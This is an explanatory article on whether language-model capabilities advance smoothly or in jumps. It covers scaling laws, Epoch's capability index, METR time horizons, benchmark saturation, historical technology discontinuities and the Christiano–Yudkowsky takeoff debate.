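# Smooth or sudden: the pace of progress in language models and how capability jumps are perceived

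## What smooth and sudden mean, and how progress is measured

A language model is a program that calculates, for any text, how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which write by picking one likely word after another. People who build, test and use these models disagree about whether progress is steady or comes in leaps. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people compare different quantities on different scales.

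Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text (strictly, each next token, which may be only a fragment of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next words more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Pretraining loss is the model's average error, calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next word and averaging over the text. Lower is better: a model that always gave the correct word a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, while a probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69. After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions or to work through problems at length.

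Users can learn little from a model's loss about what it can do, so researchers measure that with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. For instance, GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and FrontierMath contains mathematics problems up to research level. A given fall in loss may change a benchmark score a lot or hardly at all.

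### Scale, training and the calendar

"Do language models improve smoothly?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one of them often turns up in arguments about another.

To measure how ability changes with scale, researchers train a family of models with increasing amounts of compute, test each one, and plot the scores against compute or size. The debate over emergent abilities is about this kind of chart. An ability is called emergent if larger models have it and nobody could have predicted it from the smaller ones.

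Another is how a model's ability changes during a single training run. The model's developers save copies at intervals and test each one, so the horizontal axis shows how far training has gone.

The public is concerned with how the best available model changes over calendar time. The usual chart shows only frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when they are released. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, includes a model in the standard series of its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) only if the model scored higher than every earlier release.

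An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if ability rose smoothly with compute, the calendar chart would show a step if a developer used ten times as much compute for its next model and released nothing in between. A skill could also appear abruptly halfway through a training run without any user noticing, because users only see the finished model. The calendar chart also reflects causes that a careful study of scale holds constant, such as better algorithms, better data and new training methods.

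### Jumps, changes of slope and steep curves

"Sudden" is just as loose. It can describe a jump, where the level rises once and progress then continues at its old rate. It can also describe a change of slope, where the rate of progress rises and stays higher without a jump in level, or a continuous curve that keeps getting steeper, as exponential growth does. The invented index below compares the three with steady growth of 12 points a year.

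| Year | Steady | Jump of 6 points after year 2 | Change of slope after year 2 | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 112 | 110 |
| 2 | 124 | 124 | 124 | 123 |
| 3 | 136 | 142 | 142 | 140 |
| 4 | 148 | 154 | 160 | 162 |
| 5 | 160 | 166 | 178 | 191 |

In year 3, the jump and the change of slope both give a reading of 142, and the steepening curve is two points away. With any noise in the measurements, an observer that year could not tell which of the three was under way. By year 5 the readings are far apart, which is why claims about the newest model are harder to settle than claims about models two years old.

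Epoch AI fits eight candidate curves to the same data. They range from a single straight line, through two separate lines that allow both a jump and a new slope, to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI compares the curves by fitting each one to the earlier data and checking how well it predicts the later data. If several curves predict it about equally well, we can tell from the data that progress sped up, but not how.

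Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the chart's scale. A quantity that doubles every year curves upward ever more steeply on a linear scale but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Both charts are correct, so calling progress "smooth" in the sense of "close to a straight line" means little unless the scale is given.

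### Months ahead of trend

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to make the same gain. The group devised this measure to study the history of technology. In its example, the last reading was 600 units five years ago, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years.

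For language models months are the more useful unit:

months ahead of trend = (actual value − value on the trend line) ÷ (earlier progress per month)

Suppose an index rises 12 points a year, or one point a month. A model that scores 3 points above the trend line at release is 3 months ahead.

The calculation subtracts the time elapsed since the previous best model. Suppose that model scored 150 in January, exactly on a trend line that rises one point a month, and the next one arrives in May. A score of 157 would be 7 months' progress in 4 months, or 3 months ahead. A score of 154 would still look like a step on the chart, because the best score hadn't changed since January, but it would be zero months ahead. AI Impacts applies the same rule to much longer gaps. If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, the group counts no discontinuity.

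The result depends heavily on the assumed earlier trend. The same 3 points equal 6 months of progress if the index had been rising only 6 points a year. If the earlier readings were scattered, a reading above the trend line may not be surprising, so AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from an established trend. The group also waits for two jumps in a row before announcing a new, faster trend.

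### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To speak of a trend over several years one needs a yardstick that lasts several years, and single benchmarks do not. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many of them, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, the branch of statistics with which examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. The central formula is

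score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score σ(0.21 × (150 − 145.4)) = σ(0.97), or 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same model should score 59% there. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The same improvement in a model can therefore look dramatic on one test and modest on another of equal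 difficulty.

C, D and α can't be observed directly, so the statistical fit estimates them together from the scores. This works because some models were scored on more than one test. If models P and Q were both scored on an easy test, and Q and R on a hard one, Q's two scores help to estimate how much harder the second test is. P and R can then be placed on the same scale even though they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues fitted their first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a straight-line trend in the index over time would not simply reflect an assumption built into the fit.

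The predicted score depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change it. The size of the unit is also arbitrary. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale at two points, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. That would make the index an interval scale, where a unit is the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Adding new models and tests to the fit shifts the old values slightly, so scores being compared should come from the same edition.

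### METR's time horizon

The other main yardstick measures tasks by how long they take a person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool that tests trading strategies run much faster.

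METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them, over 800 attempts and 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without a human attempt the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, equipped with software that let it use tools, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

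P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

If a model has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes and, for simplicity, β is 1 with natural logarithms, its odds of success are h divided by t. On a four-hour task, the odds are 60 to 240, or one to four, which is a 20% chance. On a 15-minute task, they are four to one, or 80%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

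Because the formula uses logarithms, each equal step multiplies the horizon by the same amount. A model's lead over the trend in months is therefore the number of doublings it is ahead multiplied by the doubling time. If horizons had been doubling every six months, a model with twice the horizon the trend predicted would be six months ahead.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed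 results on the rest. The people used for comparison are closer to new hires than to people who already know the project. Horizons also vary by type of work. Using the same method, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Both measures have critics, including some of their makers. Ho and colleagues grant that no single number captures a model's capabilities. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not raise its difficulty for AI by a fixed amount.

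### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The S-shaped curve shows how saturation hides progress. If a model's capability rises in equal steps of 10 points, from 20 below the test's difficulty to 20 above it, the same ARC-AGI values give expected scores of about 1%, 11%, 50%, 89% and 99%. The score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though capability rises at a constant rate. A further rise of 20 points in capability, however sudden, could add at most about 1.5 percentage points to the score.

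Real scores show the same pattern. In data from Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.7 and scores 92% on GSM8K, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model, is nearly six index points lower and scores 91%. The curve is just as flat at the bottom. On a set of mock papers for an American school mathematics competition, GPT-4 scored 1% and Claude 2, also nearly six index points lower, scored 3%. Differences are much larger in the middle of the curve, where the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% on those papers and DeepSeek-R1, about four and a half index points higher, scored 53%.

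The curve can start above 0% and level off below 100%. Guessing alone earns 25% on average on a test with four options per question, and errors in the questions can keep even a perfect model below full marks. A model may therefore have reached the highest achievable score on a benchmark when it still seems to have room to improve.

The usual remedy is a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this makes it impossible to draw a long-term trend line through the scores. The ECI and the time horizon are both meant to solve this problem, but they still need tests that the newest models partly fail. On a very new, very hard benchmark, almost every model is on the flat bottom of the curve, so Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

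Time horizons are harder to measure for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that, as a result, its horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The analyst's choices also affect the estimates more for these models. When METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. A measurement above that limit shows that a model is strong, but it is too imprecise to reliably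 calculate how many months ahead of trend the model is.

METR published new measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR researchers graded their work.

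## The case that progress is gradual

People who think progress is gradual claim that each new model is only moderately better than the last, so the next release should not greatly surprise anyone who has followed the trend and the resources going into it. They don't usually think progress is slow. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps from one millimetre to the next but is still far too steep to ski down. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

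### Scaling laws

The most precise evidence for gradual progress concerns pretraining loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law in each of three quantities:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

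L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the dataset and C the training compute. N_c, D_c and C_c are constants whose values depend on the choice of tokens. Each formula applies only when the other quantities are not limiting the model's performance, and the third also assumes that the developer picks the best model size for the available compute.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Some of the lines in Kaplan and colleagues' data ran for more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with no sign of bending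 at the upper end. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to flatten eventually, because the loss can't reach zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word comes next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Both shrink smoothly as the model and the dataset grow.

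The two teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that, with ten times as much compute, a model should be 5.5 times larger and trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They partly attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters change at each stage of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than it would have had at the end of a shorter one, so this approach underestimated how well models trained on less data could perform.

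Hoffmann and colleagues checked their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, had been trained on 300 billion tokens with the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Loss therefore falls smoothly with compute only while the training recipe stays the same, and a better recipe can produce a one-off gain without extra compute.

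The shape of the law has held up better than the original numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still describes the loss above the floor as roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes over large but finite ranges. It treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope varies between experiments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes diminishing returns, with each doubling of model or dataset size lowering the loss by only a few percent. The formulas cover only pretraining, so they don't predict what a model gains from later training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.

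### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any results from that training. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models trained in the same way with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute, then extrapolated it to GPT-4. The prediction was highly accurate when tested on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

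OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Here the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, followed a power law. On that scale, an improvement from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

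This is good evidence that some useful skills are predictable, but the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. The forecast therefore didn't cover the problems where a sudden new ability would have been most visible.

Results on exams written for people were much less even. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5:

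| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating 260, below 5th percentile | rating 392, below 5th percentile |

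The bar exam result became a standard example of a leap. About 80% of human candidates score between 213 and 298, so a gain of 85 points took the model past most of them. The score on the writing exam did not change, so someone comparing the models by that exam alone would have seen no improvement. People who compared the two models' answers to the same prompts, without knowing which was which, preferred GPT-4's 70% of the time, a clear but not uniform improvement.

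A smooth loss curve is compatible with all of these results but doesn't predict any particular one. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that involves judging whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on the task, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### Slightly worse versions come first

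In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a case for gradual progress that doesn't depend on loss curves. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do practically any intellectual work a person can. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If the thing is valuable, the slightly worse version probably is too, and with many developers competing, one of them will build it first. By the time the best version arrives, slightly worse ones have already changed the world. Christiano expected weaker AI to raise economic growth to something like 50% a year before AI became powerful enough to double the economy in a year, probably with years between the two.

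Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in living memory. The label can also mislead because, as AI Impacts notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days.

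Critics of this argument point to human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, but only humans built a technological civilisation, which looks like a small change in the brain producing an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology. Chimpanzees are of little economic use because nothing optimised them for it. AI companies do optimise for usefulness, so he expects it to improve continuously, while features that nobody is working on may still change abruptly. The disagreement is then about whether developers can improve usefulness steadily, or whether it depends on some ingredient that helps little until it is nearly complete.

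The argument also assumes close competition, because a developer far ahead of its rivals would be under less pressure to release the slightly worse versions.

The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises a separate problem with the economic definition. AI may improve steadily for years while it is too small a part of the economy to affect total output. Suppose that AI accounts for 3% of world output in a given year and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If output in that year is set at 100, then output from three years before to two years after would be 89, 91, 94, 100, 130 and 403. It more than triples in the last year, after growing by only 46% over the previous four. Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, although the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout. A sudden advance in AI could also lead to gradual growth in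 output, because companies may take years to make use of it. GDP is therefore a reasonable measure of AI's impact, but a poor way to tell whether the technology itself advanced in jumps.

### How often past technologies jumped

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts looked for jumps in other technologies, examining 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of trend it was, calling jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a large jump that was also a clear break from the earlier trend.

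The ten were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they regard this as a loose upper limit for technology in general. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* classed 12 of 50 technologies as having had a "big" discontinuity.

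Large jumps were rare, occurring about once per thousand years of a trend's history, but on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses the causes of sudden jumps, and several of them undermine the idea that gradual inputs guarantee gradual results. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, as fast as a record-breaking ocean liner averaged in 1909, but it could not cross the Atlantic because its range was a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes improved in speed and range year by year, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, in 1919, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so gradual improvement in speed produced a jump in the record once range passed a threshold.

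The intercontinental missile followed a similar pattern, and Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted its effect. Nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics, a minimum quantity of material and the sudden, vast spending of the Manhattan Project. They released about 4,500 times as much energy per unit of weight as TNT, while earlier explosives had reached only about twice TNT's strength. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons produced explosions more cheaply. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because one famous engineer wanted to build it.

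The number of jumps varied greatly with the type of measure. Sixteen trends tracked a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and averaged 0.3. This fits Christiano's claim that people smooth out progress on whatever they are trying hardest to improve. However, six trends is a very small sample, and Grace lists whether more effort makes jumps less likely as an open question. If the pattern holds for language models, abrupt gains are more likely in abilities that developers were not working on than in overall usefulness.

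A more basic weakness of the study as a guide to language models is that its thresholds are far too high. AI Impacts looked at two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of ten years in either. But AlexNet, the 2012 system that made neural networks the leading approach to image recognition, was a few years ahead of the previous trend, and a chess program in 2008 was four years ahead. A language model four years ahead of its predecessors would be astonishing. The base rate is a reason to doubt that decades of progress will arrive overnight, but it has little bearing on jumps of six months or a year.

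Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a jump is often the start of faster progress.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumption

The most detailed case for gradual progress comes from Google DeepMind, whose plan for making advanced AI safe relies on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out that plan. One of its five core assumptions is "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase, without large jumps relative to those inputs. This assumption allows the company to test its safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without having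 to plan for a system of unlimited ability.

Shah and colleagues' assumption allows for sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They consider a jump too large if a model goes in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. A jump in one skill worries them less, because real tasks usually need several skills and the weakest will limit the model's performance.

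One argument for gradual progress combines AI Impacts' historical evidence with an explanation of why well-funded fields should progress smoothly. Researchers divide the work into many small problems. If all of them must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If solving any one of them brings progress, total progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, so one large contribution matters less. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first.

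For language models, the evidence comes from averages over many tasks. Shah and colleagues cite Gadre and others, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less compute than the model itself required. Owen's predictions for broad benchmarks were off by up to 20 points when he extrapolated to models with ten times the compute. The compute in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase took around 20 months. An error of 20 points over that period rules out a leap from useless to perfect, but users could still find a new model surprisingly good.

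Progress on individual tasks is less regular. Shah and colleagues acknowledge many reports of emergent abilities, but say that the jump was no more than 50 percentage points on most of those tasks. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on MAWPS, a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. The first jump came with more than ten times the compute of the previous model, and the second with probably about ten times. The jumps might have looked less abrupt with smaller increases in compute between models.

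Fifty points is a generous limit. A coding tool whose success rate rises from 20% to 65% stays within it, yet has gone from a curiosity to something a programmer might use every day. Shah and colleagues chose the standard with complex and dangerous plans in mind, which a model would have to carry out reliably. The standard is reasonable for that purpose, but meeting it doesn't show that progress feels gradual to users.

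Some researchers have argued that many jumps come from the way tests are scored and disappear under a different scoring rule. Shah and colleagues accept that this explains many cases, but add that people often care about the original, jumpy score, and that a smoother one may be easy to find only with hindsight.

Shah and colleagues also name four developments that could break the assumption. The first is a shift to an entirely different way of building AI, which would make them reconsider their whole approach. The second is a new training technique within the current approach, which might start from a much higher level and then follow its own scaling law. They consider this unlikely but do not rule it out. The third is better elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model through prompts, tools or further training. If outsiders found a powerful method that worked on models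 already in use, many people would gain new capabilities at once, before anyone had tested them for safety. The fourth is that models might pass a threshold, such as a level of coherent reasoning that makes many other skills possible. They find this the most persuasive argument for future jumps, but reply that other technologies have thresholds too and jumps in them are still rare.

Progress that is continuous in their sense can also be sudden in calendar time. Research effort, including research done by AI, is one of the inputs. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance of a large jump over a period of months if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. They would still count the jump as continuous, because the amount of research would have jumped too.

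## The case that progress comes in jumps

People who expect jumps mostly accept the scaling laws, but they deny that everything else must change smoothly because inputs grow and loss falls smoothly. Some mean that a single skill, such as arithmetic, can appear between one model and the next. Others expect a jump in general intelligence that would transform the world, which is a much bigger claim with much weaker evidence.

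### Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, debated Christiano in writing in autumn 2021. He accepted that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, but he thought this showed very little, because a design that is 95% complete may have almost none of the effect of the finished one. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

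One of Yudkowsky's models for such thresholds was a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If it is 0.999, about one neutron remains after 10,000 generations for every 22,000 at the start. If it is 1.001, each original neutron has turned into about 22,000. A tiny, continuous change in the reactor can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Yudkowsky thought AI might cross a similar threshold when it becomes good enough at improving itself.

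Christiano replied that an AI able to transform itself in a day would come years after one that could do it in a month, and somebody would have used the slower one first. The reactor example doesn't settle this, because crossing the threshold guarantees growth, but the speed of that growth depends on how long each generation lasts. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, their number doubles every 693 generations. In a reactor that takes very little time, but if each generation were a month of AI research, doubling would take 58 years.

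Yudkowsky also doubted that loss curves measure what people care about. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, continued the loss trend of GPT-2, yet it seemed to him to have gained a whole range of abilities at once. In his view, the percentage drop in loss gave almost no idea of how far ahead of GPT-2 it was. A scaling law may predict that the next model's loss will be 2.0 instead of 2.1, but it doesn't predict which abilities the model will gain as a result.

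Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book extrapolated the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky thought Moravec projected that growth correctly but drew the wrong conclusions about AI because the projection left out algorithms. Christiano read the same book as predicting human-level AI around 2030, which he thought was a rather good forecast for 1988.

### What the human brain shows

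Yudkowsky gave much more weight to the step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to make technology. Yudkowsky objected that it wasn't selecting for nuclear engineering in humans either. It selected for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brain turned out to be capable of physics, chemistry and metallurgy. He concluded that some small changes in design bring competence in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across one of them.

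Christiano thought the change was less abrupt than it looks. Primate brains had been growing quickly for millions of years, chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, and he guessed that the main difference between them and humans was brain size. Yudkowsky objected that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as humans', so the design must matter a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher, answered that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between brain cells.

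Yudkowsky granted that most of the improvements in the brain's design probably came before the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. If so, the brain improved gradually over a very long time but its effect on the world came suddenly, much as aeroplanes improved for years before one could cross the Atlantic. That is a good reason not to infer smooth effects from smooth technical progress. But it is only one case, and it is a poor guide to timing, because a change that is sudden by evolutionary standards can still take thousands of years.

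### Jumps in neglected fields

The debaters also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend with few new ideas. Christiano accepted that there had been a jump. His best guess was that AlphaGo's strongest successor was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, enough to count as a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard. He attributed the jump to the earlier neglect of computer Go. A single programmer had done most of the work on one of the best earlier programs, whereas DeepMind had a large team and far more computing power.

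Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from very little practice. By one rough estimate, it needed a quarter as much practice as MuZero, an earlier system from DeepMind. Yudkowsky thought a gain of that size might refute Christiano's view that progress is smooth. Christiano did not find another fourfold gain astonishing, because few people were working on the test and he guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold.

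Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about where the most important advances will come from. Christiano conceded that his view depends on these advances coming from a crowded field, while Yudkowsky thought they could easily come from an unusual area of research that nobody had invested in. Language models have since become one of the most heavily funded technologies in the world, so if Christiano is right, jumps as large as AlphaGo's should now be rare in language models.

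Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky made so few predictions. If a theory allows both jumps and smooth progress, a jump is evidence for it only if the jump was more probable under that theory than under its rival. The two men did later record different odds on how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

One can claim that particular skills appear abruptly without holding any theory about general intelligence. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that the overall performance of language models is predictable but their specific abilities are not. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any given day.

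The main example is adding two three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of these sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, barely better than guessing, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

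A model can learn a task suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth, because any one task makes up a tiny part of what the model predicts. Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

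Gradualists have two replies. First, the percentage of sums with every digit right may not reflect steady improvement on individual digits, a point that is part of the later dispute over Wei and colleagues' work on emergent abilities. Second, the full GPT-3 model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, so nobody can tell from these scores whether accuracy jumped at some size in between or climbed steeply all the way. Still, a rise of 72 percentage points between two neighbouring models is well above the 50 points that Shah and colleagues reported as the limit for most emergent abilities.

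A contributor to the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* suggested that the smooth loss curve is made of jumps. In this view, a model learns hundreds or thousands of separate things, each with its own plateau and breakthrough, and the average looks smooth because the breakthroughs come at different times. For example, if 1,000 equally important skills each appear all at once, but only ten appear with each increase in compute, the average rises by one percentage point each time.

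However, the same arithmetic supports the gradualists. If a model's usefulness depends on a thousand skills, its usefulness should also rise smoothly, even if each skill appears suddenly. The contributor replied that, in practice, scores on real tasks still jump even when combined. This depends partly on how many tasks are averaged and which ones, since the 17-task average that Gadre and others studied was highly predictable.

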